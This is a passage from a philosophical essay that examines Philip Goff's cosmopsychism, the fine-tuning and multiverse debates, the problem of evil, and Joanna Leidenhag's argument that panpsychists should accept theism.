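Axiarchists might instead say that nothing causes the universe to exist, and that it exists because it is good, in a non-causal sense of "because". Mulgan compares this to logic. The laws of logic rule out any world containing a round square, but they don't cause anything. If there were similar laws of value, they could rule out bad worlds in the same way. But the comparison fails at the most important point, because logic requires only that any world that exists is consistent, and it would be consistent for nothing to exist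 at all. Axiarchists have to claim that the laws of value rule this out.

Leslie thinks it is a mistake to ask what gives goodness the power to create a universe, just as it is a mistake to ask what makes pain feel worse than pleasure. Donahue replies that we can see why no mechanism is needed to make pain bad, but not why goodness could create a universe without one. This is a good reply, but it shows only that axiarchism is mysterious, not that it is false. Axiarchists also have to explain why a world that exists because it is good contains so much suffering.

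In a 2018 essay, Goff argued that a conscious universe would make axiarchism easier to understand. *Philip Goff returns with panpsychism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018) quotes and attacks the essay. We understand how people often do things because they are good, since people can see that something is good and act accordingly. If the universe can do the same, it could recognize the value of life and set the physical constants to permit it. But the universe must exist before it can act, so this would explain the constants but not why there is a universe.

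### Many universes

Lewis prefers the multiverse. On this hypothesis, new universes condense out of a larger, rapidly expanding space, and each acquires its own version of the laws of physics. Nearly all are lifeless, but with enough universes, a few will permit life. We find ourselves in one of those because we couldn't exist anywhere else. Lewis admits that the multiverse is "barely a hypothesis" at present, and that some physicists object strongly to positing universes that nobody can observe.

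Goff thinks the reasoning behind the multiverse explanation is fallacious, following arguments by the philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White. He imagines Sara, who walks into a casino where the first person she meets is having an amazing run of luck. She concludes that the casino must be full, since with thousands of players somebody is likely to win big. But a full casino only makes it more likely that someone will win, not that this person will. Similarly, Goff argues, other universes make it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does.

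Sara could have seen someone lose, whereas we couldn't have observed a lifeless universe. Goff removes this difference by adding a hidden sniper who will shoot Sara before she sees anything unless the first person is winning. She now couldn't have observed a loss, but she still can't infer that the casino is full.

Suppose instead that Sara is asleep at home, and a friend will wake her and bring her to the casino only if somebody there wins big. If her friend wakes her, she does have evidence that the casino is full. You are more like this Sara if you, or someone in your position, could have existed in whichever universe had life. If you could have existed only in this universe, you are like the Sara who walks in.

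Yoaav Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Jeffrey Sanford Russell argue that leading theories of this kind of evidence support the multiverse. According to their abstract, which exapologist (2021) reproduces in *Fantastic New Paper on Fine-Tuning as Evidence for a Multiverse*, the fact that our universe contains life confirms, under ideal conditions, that there are many universes. Saad reaches a similar conclusion in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist*, although he acknowledges that our real situation is more complicated than the simplest models. Their work makes it hard to accept Goff's claim that the inference is simply a fallacy.

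Goff's other objection is that most observers in a multiverse may not see a universe like ours. The physicist Roger Penrose calculated that in one popular kind of multiverse, observers who see an orderly universe ten times smaller than ours hugely outnumber those who see one as large as ours. The most common observers would be Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of disorder and last only briefly. If this is right, we should be astonished to find ourselves in a universe like ours. The objection is serious for that kind of multiverse, but physicists might find a version that avoids it, since, as Lewis admits, there is not yet a real theory.

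*Panpsychism and Ensemble Explanations* argues that panpsychism undermines the multiverse explanation of why a universe supports life. The paper notes that most conscious subjects would be inanimate if panpsychism were true. Lifeless universes would then contain conscious subjects too, so a conscious subject would not have to find itself in a universe with life. A panpsychist could reply that only living things can wonder about fine-tuning, so anyone who wonders about it must be in a universe with life. But the two theories are still awkward to combine.

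Goff also argues that his theory is simpler, since it adds properties to a universe we already believe in, while the multiverse adds an enormous number of new universes. The advantage seems small, because to choose among the universes it might become, Goff's universe must represent the complete future of each one. His theory replaces the multiverse with a single mind that contains all of these descriptions.

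*God, Fine-tuning and the Multiverse* makes another attempt to explain fine-tuning by a conscious universe, based on pantheism and integrated information theory. But that theory doesn't allow conscious systems to overlap, so you could not be conscious if the whole universe were. Supporters would have to change the theory before they could use it in this way.

### God and suffering

Theists can explain fine-tuning by saying that a perfectly good God would want living creatures to exist. Goff thinks his own view is simpler. Scientists care more about how many kinds of thing a theory posits than about how many things of each kind. A theory with twelve kinds of particle is simpler than one with thirteen, even if it implies more particles in total. God would be a new kind of thing, immaterial and outside nature, while Goff's cosmic mind is what the physical universe is like in itself.

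Donahue replies that God is simpler in other ways. Unlimited power is simpler than power with particular limits, just as it is simpler to suppose that all electrons have the same mass than that all but a few do. He adds that some theists identify God with goodness itself, which lets them explain both value and the universe by one thing, whereas Goff has to posit value separately. This advantage depends on whether it makes sense to ground goodness in God, which philosophers have disputed since Plato.

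Goff's main objection to theism is the problem of evil, the argument that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would not allow the suffering we find in the world. In Aeon's *Why our universe can have cosmic purpose without God*, he describes struggling to reconcile this argument with the argument from fine-tuning, which he also found convincing. He then realised that the two were compatible, because fine-tuning supports only some kind of purpose, not necessarily a perfect creator.

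Theists often answer that suffering makes possible some greater good, such as free will or serious moral choices. Writing for Oxford University Press (2024), Goff compares God to a doctor who kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. The doctor may increase well-being in the world, but has no right to kill the patient. Goff thinks a creator would similarly have no right to kill people with earthquakes and tsunamis for a greater good.

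Chan and Chan (2024), in *On Philip Goff’s case for agentive cosmopsychism*, argue that two important premises of Goff's case are not rationally acceptable. According to Donahue, they answer the example of the doctor by saying that killing one innocent baby would be permissible if it were the only way to save everyone in New York, or the whole human species. So it is not always wrong to harm someone for a greater good. Many people would agree about the human species, but it doesn't follow that God may do the same, because God, unlike us, would never face an emergency in which killing was the only way to save people.

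This suggests a problem for Goff, too. The doctor is not all-powerful and can save the other five only by killing the patient, yet Goff still thinks the killing is wrong. His universe is in a similar position, because it chose constants it knew would lead to earthquakes for the sake of the good that life would bring. If the doctor's limited power is no excuse, it is hard to see why the universe's should be. Goff could say the universe is more like parents who have a child, knowing that the child will sometimes suffer. But that comparison makes the right to harm less important, and the main objection to God becomes that God could have created life less painfully.

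Snoke asks why a universe that could foresee suffering created anything at all. Goff's universe had no choice about existing, but it could easily have chosen to stay lifeless, since almost any other values of the physical constants would have ruled out life. Goff must therefore say that the good in life justifies the suffering, as many theists do.

Some theists reply to the problem of evil that we shouldn't expect to understand God's reasons. Donahue mentions the philosopher Kirk Durston, who argues that any event has so many later consequences that we can't tell whether the world would have been better without it. Goff points out that this reply is a problem for anyone who also argues from fine-tuning to God, because if we can't tell what God would do, we can't tell whether God would create life. This is a strong point, though theists might say that we can know life is good in general without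 being able to judge particular events.

### Could the universe have done better?

Donahue argues that suffering is also evidence against a conscious universe. The laws of physics didn't make the Holocaust inevitable, so a universe that always does the best thing physics allows should have prevented it. In *Cosmopsychism and the Problem of Evil*, Cawdron (2023) also examines whether Goff's theory escapes this problem. Panpsychism could even make the problem worse because, as Coleman warns, our brains may contain suffering subjects that other theories don't recognise.

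Goff's first reply was that the universe might have made reality as good as its power allowed, and that he could restrict its power further if necessary. He does so in *Cosmological fine-tuning*, where his limited God can choose the constants but is "unable to fiddle" with the universe afterwards, which explains why God did not stop the Holocaust.

It also conflicts with the original theory, on which the universe's choices determine everything that happens. Suppose physics leaves two outcomes open, as quantum theory seems to allow. If the universe chooses between them, it can still influence events and is responsible for not doing better. If the outcome is random, something happens that the universe didn't choose. Goff could avoid this dilemma by saying that everything after the Planck epoch is inevitable, but Donahue notes that Goff rejects determinism.

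Donahue considers that the universe might control the constants but not its initial conditions, and replies that some of the initial conditions are fine-tuned as well. The density of matter in the early universe varied by about one part in 100,000. If matter had been much smoother, dark energy would have scattered it before stars could form, and if it had been much lumpier, it would have collapsed into black holes. Entropy, a measure of disorder, also had to start very low.

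Goff had already noticed the difficulty about entropy. If the universe could arrange matter however it liked, it could have arranged it much better. He suggests that the universe could choose the level of entropy but not the exact arrangement of matter. It might have put itself into a quantum state that combined many arrangements with the same entropy, one of which then became real at random. This is possible, but the theory now requires the universe to have a very particular set of powers, enough to make life possible but not enough to make it much better.

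Donahue compares these limits to the demon who wanted one sequence of heads and tails. The comparison is only partly fair, because a limit can be worth adding if it explains enough. If a limit makes the theory 100 times less likely at the start but makes the suffering we observe 1,000 times more likely, it improves the theory's odds by a factor of ten. Goff similarly says that limited theism is slightly more complex than traditional theism but fits the facts about suffering better. The single rule that God can't interfere after the beginning accounts for a great deal of suffering. The rule about entropy is much more like the demon, because Goff seems to need it only to protect his theory.

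Donahue also objects to the idea that the constants took their values during the Planck epoch. He compares it to Carroll's suggestion that gravity might suddenly become repulsive in 2100, which nobody takes seriously even though it fits all our evidence so far. The comparison is too harsh, because physicists already know that their theories don't describe the Planck epoch, and the multiverse that Lewis favours also has laws that settle early on.

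Donahue reports that Chan and Chan object that Goff must accept more brute facts than theists do, including the existence of the universe, the laws of physics and the limits on the universe's power. But Goff thinks the laws simply describe those limits, so the objection counts the same fact twice. He accepts that something must remain unexplained, and says the theist's God is also unexplained. Theists can still answer that the universe's limits are a further unexplained fact, and that an unlimited God would have no such limits.

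Donahue thinks theism explains fine-tuning better than a conscious universe, teleological laws, axiarchism, or the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. He admits that this doesn't make theism more likely than not. If each of these four alternatives had a 15% probability, theism could be more likely than any one of them, but there would still be a 60% chance that one of the four was true.

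## Does panpsychism lead back to God?

The debate about fine-tuning usually treats God and a conscious universe as competing explanations. The theologian Joanna Leidenhag, herself a panpsychist, thinks people should believe in both. In *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism*, Leidenhag (2021) argues that the reasoning that leads philosophers to panpsychism should also lead them to believe in a creator.

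### From minds to a creator

Leidenhag begins with the claim, familiar from Nagel and Strawson, that experience could not emerge from matter that had none. She thinks that panpsychists who say this must be relying on a general principle. It might be the principle of sufficient reason, which says that every fact has an explanation. Or it might be a causal principle, which says that every contingent thing, meaning one that might not have existed, has a cause that already contains whatever is most valuable in its effect. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

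1. Panpsychists reject the emergence of minds from mindless matter because it would have no explanation or no adequate cause.
2. In doing so, they rely on the principle of sufficient reason or the causal principle.
3. Both principles apply to the universe as a whole as well as to minds.
4. The universe is contingent, so it has a cause or a reason outside itself.
5. The series of causes or reasons must end in something that could not have failed to exist, which is God.

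Arguments of this kind are called cosmological arguments. Hume and Kant attacked them by questioning their underlying principles, but Leidenhag says panpsychists can't do this because they have already used those principles against physicalists.

She accepts that panpsychism can explain human minds, but thinks it doesn't explain why consciousness exists at all. Similarly, a cook might say that a soup is salty because every ingredient was salty, which explains the soup's saltiness but not why there is any salt.

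Bertrand Russell thought the universe needed no explanation. Everything in it might have a cause, he argued, but it doesn't follow that the whole has one, just as every human being has a mother but the human race does not. Leidenhag replies that panpsychists can't treat the whole so differently from its parts. If consciousness is the inner nature of everything, the universe would cease to exist without it, so if that consciousness is contingent, the universe is too. Even if this shows that the universe is contingent, Russell could still deny that every contingent thing has an explanation. Leidenhag's argument therefore depends on whether panpsychists are committed to that principle.

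### A narrower demand

In *Should panpsychists be Christians?*, Goff (2023) replies that panpsychists need only what he calls minimal rationalism, the claim that when one thing emerges from another, the natures of the two must explain how. A party, for example, meets this demand because it consists in what the guests are doing. But the demand doesn't apply to fundamental things, because they don't emerge from anything.

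This reply seems to defeat the argument as it stands. Leidenhag quotes Strawson's remark that if brute emergence made sense, existence could emerge from non-existence. But an unexplained universe need not have emerged from anything. If it has always existed, or if time began with it, there was never a state of nothingness before it.

Leidenhag also argues that it matters where in a theory the unexplained facts come. Physicalists who call the emergence of minds a brute fact leave unexplained what they set out to explain, and she thinks Russell does the same with the universe. But panpsychists set out to explain minds, and they don't leave human minds unexplained. Her own comparison is with jokes, which may open with something arbitrary but can't end with it. This even favours Goff, because the basic conscious things come at the beginning of his theory. She could answer that God comes earlier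 still, but that helps only if God's existence is less puzzling than the universe's.

The causal principle, that causes must resemble their effects, implies that a conscious universe has a conscious cause, so it might seem more promising for theism. But it also makes it hard to see how an immaterial God could produce matter. Theists can answer that whatever an all-powerful being wills must happen. This is true by definition, but it doesn't explain how willing something makes it exist. A panpsychist who finds it unintelligible that neurons could produce feelings may find creation by will equally unintelligible.

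### If everything has a reason

Panpsychists also have grounds for not accepting the principle of sufficient reason in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* gives a simple formulation, which amounts to this:

if F is a fact, then F has a sufficient reason

This version of the principle allows no brute facts. In other versions, the principle applies only to certain facts, or is true but not necessarily true.

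The best-known objection is that the full principle makes every truth necessary. In *Modal Fatalism*, Pruss (2009) sets out a version that Peter van Inwagen published in 1983. It begins with a single statement, P, that joins every contingent truth, such as that you had tea this morning and that the earth has one moon.

1. P is contingent, because it would have been false if any part of it had been false.
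2. If every truth has a sufficient reason, some truth Q is the sufficient reason for P.
3. If Q is necessary, and a sufficient reason guarantees what it explains, then P is necessary too, which contradicts the first step.
4. If Q is contingent, it is already part of P, so it explains itself, which no contingent truth can do.
5. So either there are no contingent truths, or some truth has no sufficient reason.

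The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza accepted that there are no contingent truths. He held that everything follows from a single substance, which he called God or Nature, as necessarily as the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. *The Principle of Sufficient Reason in Spinoza* (Lin, 2013) examines what Spinoza thought required an explanation and what he counted as one. Spinoza was also a kind of panpsychist, though his God has no purposes and chooses nothing. He thought every body has a corresponding idea in God's mind and that all things are animate to some degree.

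Leibniz, who gave the principle its name, combined it with belief in a creator. He thought the basic things are monads, simple mind-like substances that have perceptions, though most are not aware of what they perceive. A necessary God chose to create the best possible world of monads. To avoid Spinoza's conclusion, Leibniz said that God's reasons "incline without necessitating", so God could have created a worse world but certainly would not. Critics doubt that this leaves God any real alternative, since a perfectly good God could hardly have chosen otherwise.

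Theists today often weaken the principle. In *Leibniz's Cosmological Argument and the PSR*, Craig says he worded his version to avoid van Inwagen's objection. His version requires an explanation for everything that exists, either in its own nature or in an external cause, but not for every fact. Others say that a reason can explain something without guaranteeing it. For example, you chose tea because you like it, even if you could have chosen coffee.

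This creates a difficulty for Leidenhag. Panpsychists reject emergence because they want the nature of the parts to guarantee the experience of the whole. If every fact needs a reason that guarantees it, the universe could not have been otherwise, and her fourth step is false. If reasons need not guarantee what they explain, the principle no longer rules out emergence. A theist could then explain experience by saying that purely physical brains produce it under a law that God chose for good reasons. Leidenhag needs a principle that forbids emergence but allows a contingent universe, and it isn't clear that panpsychists already accept one.

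One could still argue for the principle without assuming it is self-evident. *Ex Nihilo Nihil Fit* offers three such arguments, including one from the predictability of the world. If things could exist for no reason, it is hard to say why bricks don't keep appearing from nowhere. This is some evidence that bricks can't appear without a cause, but a universe with no time before it is a very different case.

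### A universe that explains itself

Although Goff thinks that panpsychists may accept a brute universe, in 2023 he did not want to do so himself. He gave this argument:

1. There must be an explanation of why there is something rather than nothing.
2. There can be such an explanation only if something explains its own existence.
3. So something explains its own existence.

Goff contrasts a self-explaining thing with a square circle. Once you understand what a square circle would be, you see that it can't exist, whereas if you fully understood a self-explaining thing, you would see that it had to exist. He admits that we have no positive idea of any such thing, but thinks that nothing else would be an adequate explanation. Even if, as Penrose has suggested, an earlier universe produced ours, and a still earlier one produced that, without end, we could ask why there has always been this series,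 and not an endless series of ghosts or nothing at all.

Axiarchists would reject the second step, since they think the world exists because it is good. But the first step is more doubtful. Goff accepts it because it seems more clearly true to him than the existence of the table in front of him, though less clearly true than 2 + 2 = 4. Since he trusts his senses about the table, he thinks he should trust this stronger impression too.

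However, the strength of an impression is a poor guide to its reliability. If you doubt that you see a table, you can touch it or ask someone else, and people nearly always agree. Nobody can similarly check whether the universe has an explanation, and many philosophers who have thought hard about the question don't share Goff's impression. He recognises that the argument is for people who rank these impressions as he does.

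Even if something explains its own existence, Goff doubts that it must be God. For all we can tell, an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being might or might not exist. If such a being explains its own existence, it must do so through some feature we can't conceive of, and the universe might have such a feature too. He thinks we should prefer the universe as the self-explaining thing because we already believe it exists.

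Leidenhag had already raised three difficulties for panpsychists who think the universe exists necessarily, such as D. S. Clarke and Freya Mathews. One is that cosmologists think our universe had a beginning and will eventually run down, whereas a necessary thing can't fail to exist. Goff replies that all times may be equally real, in which case the universe could have a first moment without having come into existence, much as a road has a starting point. Or the quantum vacuum, the lowest-energy state of the fields physicists describe, might have always existed and produced our universe. Both these proposals and the idea of a cause outside nature are speculative.

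Her next difficulty is that everything that follows from a necessary universe would be necessary too, unless the universe had a will that could have chosen differently. Agentive cosmopsychists believe it has such a will, so they can answer as theists do.

The remaining difficulty is that we can conceive of there being no universe. Panpsychists who say that this is conceivable but impossible can't easily object when physicalists say the same about zombies. Goff can reply that conceivability is a guide to possibility only for things we completely understand, and nobody completely understands the universe. But if the universe were nothing but experience, and we knew what experience is by having it, there would be no hidden feature to make the universe exist. A universe that explains its own existence must therefore have a nature beyond experience as we know it. Theists need a similar answer,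 because we can also conceive of there being no God. Leidenhag notes that some theists, including Swinburne, don't claim that God's existence is logically necessary.

### Where explanations stop

The three stopping places compare as follows:

| Stopping point | What it would explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A brute universe of conscious things | Human minds, if simpler minds can combine or a larger one can divide. | Why there is a universe, why its basic things are conscious, and why it has these laws. |
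| A self-explaining universe | Why there is something rather than nothing. | What it is about the universe that makes it exist, and why it has any features it could have lacked. |
| A necessary God | Why there is a universe, and perhaps why it contains minds. | What it is about God that makes God exist, and why God made this universe if another was possible. |

A self-explaining universe and a necessary God both require us to suppose that something must exist without seeing why. Theists can add that a perfect being is a more natural candidate for necessary existence than a universe with some particular amount of dark energy. This is reasonable, but it appeals to simplicity and doesn't follow from the principle of sufficient reason. A brute universe, which has no explanation, is the most modest of the three options and will satisfy anyone who doesn't think that everything must have one.

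### Theists who are panpsychists

Even if Leidenhag's argument fails, panpsychists can believe in God for other reasons. She thinks panpsychism and theism answer different questions. Panpsychists can explain what makes an animal conscious, and theists can explain why a world with conscious ingredients exists. She advises theists not to treat God as an extra cause that inserts a mind into each body.

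Christian tradition has some room for panpsychism. Many Christians have believed that God creates each soul separately, but a minority have held that children inherit their souls from their parents, a view called traducianism. Some versions are quite close to panpsychism, holding that egg and sperm carry simple soul-stuff that develops into a human soul.

Leidenhag also suggests that theists should expect a conscious universe. If God wanted creatures to relate to, it is hard to see why God would make so much matter that feels nothing. This gives theists a modest reason to favour panpsychism, but an electron's faint experience would hardly enable it to relate to God.

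Belief in God can also weaken the case for panpsychism. Many people become panpsychists because it seems miraculous that unconscious matter produces minds. Someone who believes in an all-powerful creator can accept that God set up laws linking brains to experiences, as many theistic dualists do. A theistic panpsychist therefore needs another reason to think that matter is conscious, such as the view's simplicity or the hope of explaining how pain can make an arm move.

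### How God might act in a conscious world

In *Galileo's Error*, Goff argued that if God intervened in nature, scientists would notice events without physical causes. Leidenhag replies that Christians have often thought that God works through physical causes. Followers of Thomas Aquinas hold that God is the primary cause who keeps everything in existence, while fire, rain and human beings are secondary causes with real effects of their own. A physicist tracing the secondary causes would find no gap where God acts. This account doesn't require panpsychism, because God could sustain unconscious matter in the same way.

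Leidenhag thinks panpsychism helps explain how God could be present inside things. God might be present to a creature within its experience, as one person is to another, and might influence it from there. Her examples include comforting people, mending broken legs, and moving water molecules to open a path through the Red Sea. She says scientists might not notice these actions, because in a panpsychist world physical causes alone never fully explain an event.

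Swinburne says that God is everywhere in the sense of being able to affect every place. Goff thinks this misses the closeness that mystics describe. He sees an advantage in panpsychism, because a divine mind could be closer to the world if the world consisted of conscious things.

But explaining God's presence doesn't explain how God could change anything. Most Russellian monists think matter's inner nature doesn't alter the equations of physics. If the Red Sea parted, the water would move in a way those equations did not predict, whether God pushed it from outside or influenced it from within. Leidenhag can answer that scientists can't test for rare, free acts of God. That seems right, but a dualist or a physicalist about human minds could give the same answer.

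Some theologians suggest that God acts through quantum chance. Goff objects, much as Papineau did about minds, that changing the probabilities would still break the laws. He prefers Plantinga's view that laws describe only what happens when nothing outside nature interferes. God could then intervene without violating any law, but again this has nothing to do with whether matter is conscious.

### A God who persuades

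Panpsychism has a more essential role in process theology, which grew out of Whitehead's philosophy. For Whitehead, the world consists of momentary events, each with some experience of what came before and some freedom in how it responds. God offers each event better possibilities but can't force it to accept them. Religion Online's *Overtures to a Relational God* summarises this as "God proposes", while the event "disposes". It adds that Whitehead's God must be the supreme example of the principles that govern everything else, rather than an exception to them. If God acts only by persuasion, God can influence atoms only if they are able to respond.

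According to the process theologian David Ray Griffin, God could not stop the Holocaust because the Nazis ignored God's attempts to persuade them. Leidenhag objects that process theology doesn't explain why suffering is so unequally distributed and doesn't guarantee that good will win. Goff replies that human choices and natural processes beyond God's control can explain the inequality. He adds that a Christian could hope for a good ending without believing that God's nature guarantees one.

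He finds the Christian miracles harder to explain. It is unclear how Jesus could have risen from the dead or fed five thousand people if God can only persuade, or why God doesn't do such things more often if God can do them. The theologian Thomas Jay Oord has tried to reconcile miracles with a God who can't control others. In *The Amipotent God is Neither Externally Nor Voluntarily Limited*, Oord says this inability comes mainly from God's loving nature, whereas earlier process thinkers attributed it to laws or powers that God has to work with.

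But process theology doesn't provide the creator that Leidenhag's argument calls for. Process theologians usually deny that God made the world from nothing, and Whitehead thought that God and the world exist alongside and affect each other. We could still ask why both God and the world exist.

### Is the universe God, or in God?

Pantheists identify God with the universe, while panentheists believe the universe is in God but God is more than the universe. According to Oord, the word "panentheism" dates from the nineteenth century and became better known in the twentieth through the process philosopher Charles Hartshorne.

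Pantheism and panentheism both differ from panpsychism. A micropsychist can believe that there are countless tiny minds and no God, and a panentheist can believe that God contains a great deal of unconscious matter. *God, Fine-tuning and the Multiverse* argues that panpsychism follows from pantheism. If God is conscious and identical to the universe, then the universe is conscious, so cosmopsychism is true. But it doesn't follow that each electron has its own experience, just as your being conscious doesn't imply that each of your cells is.

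Cosmopsychism fits both pantheism and panentheism well. Philosophers have used it to develop models of both and to challenge belief in the traditional God, according to Cawdron's abstract, reproduced in *Cawdron's New Paper on Agentive Cosmopsychism and the Problem of Evil* (exapologist, 2023). But if human minds are parts of God's mind, believers must explain how one subject can contain others. An all-knowing, loving God would have to contain human ignorance and a murderer's hatred. Leidenhag avoids this problem because she believes that God created minds distinct from God's own. For her, the deepest division is between God and everything God made, including both consciousness and matter.

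### Goff's change of view

Goff has moved closer to theism. He was raised Catholic but refused to be confirmed at 14. According to Footnotes2Plato's *Renewing Religion* (2025), he later accepted physicalism, then turned to panpsychism because he found it incoherent to reduce minds to physical processes, so his panpsychism did not begin as a defence of religion. In 2024 he announced that he had become a heretical Christian.

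The change was less sudden than it may sound. Goff had already written in *Coming Out as a Liberal Christian*, 21 years after refusing confirmation, that he had "recently found religion". He did not, however, believe in a supernatural person or in the bodily resurrection of Jesus. In his 2023 reply to Leidenhag, he called suffering very strong evidence against an all-powerful, perfectly good God. He thought a God of limited power offered the best hope of making Christianity plausible, but he did not argue that Christianity was true.

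By the end of 2024 Goff was defending that limited God. In *A God of Limited Power*, he argues that such a God can explain both fine-tuning and suffering, and that Christianity "makes a lot more sense" on this view. An all-powerful God would not need to become human to give people eternal life, but Goff suggests that a limited God might. A timeless, immaterial God may be so unlike us that we can share God's existence only if God first shares ours. Goff regards life after death as a reasonable hope, since a loving God would want to preserve our minds, though God might be unable to.

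In *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (Ferriss, 2025), Goff mentions Leidenhag among the Christian thinkers who influenced him. He credits her with showing how well panpsychism fits a spiritual picture of reality, but doesn't mention her argument from sufficient reason. He was also drawn to Eastern Orthodox Christianity, with its emphasis on God and the universe becoming one, and to the idea that the first Christians had visions of the risen Jesus without seeing or touching a body. In Big Think's *Is the universe conscious?*, he says he still doesn't believe in the virgin birth or an all-powerful God. He thinks faith is more about trust and commitment than certainty, and has put his confidence in his own version of Christianity at close to 50%.

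His recent descriptions of God are hard to combine. In the 2025 article on fine-tuning by Lewis and colleagues, he identifies God with the physical universe. But he told Ferriss that God and the universe may only partly overlap, which is closer to panentheism. The timeless, immaterial God of his essay on limited power doesn't sound like a physical universe. He presents some of these ideas only as possibilities, so he may not have settled on one.

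He also seems to have changed his mind about brute facts. In 2023 he found it almost as hard to accept an unexplained universe as to accept that 2 + 2 = 5. In the 2025 article, he says that we have to accept something as unexplained, and that believers in a limited God can accept God's existence as unexplained, as he thinks traditional theists do. If so, he can no longer use the demand for a complete explanation to support his own view.

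None of this required Goff to give up panpsychism, but it has made his theory less of a rival to theism. He still rejects an all-powerful creator, mainly because of suffering, an objection that doesn't depend on panpsychism. He can still claim that his theory is simpler than traditional theism if God is the physical universe. That advantage is much smaller if God is partly something else, because he then also believes in something beyond the universe. Other panpsychists have not followed him. When Goff asked Chalmers whether he had any religious feelings, Chalmers answered, "Only that the universe is cool."
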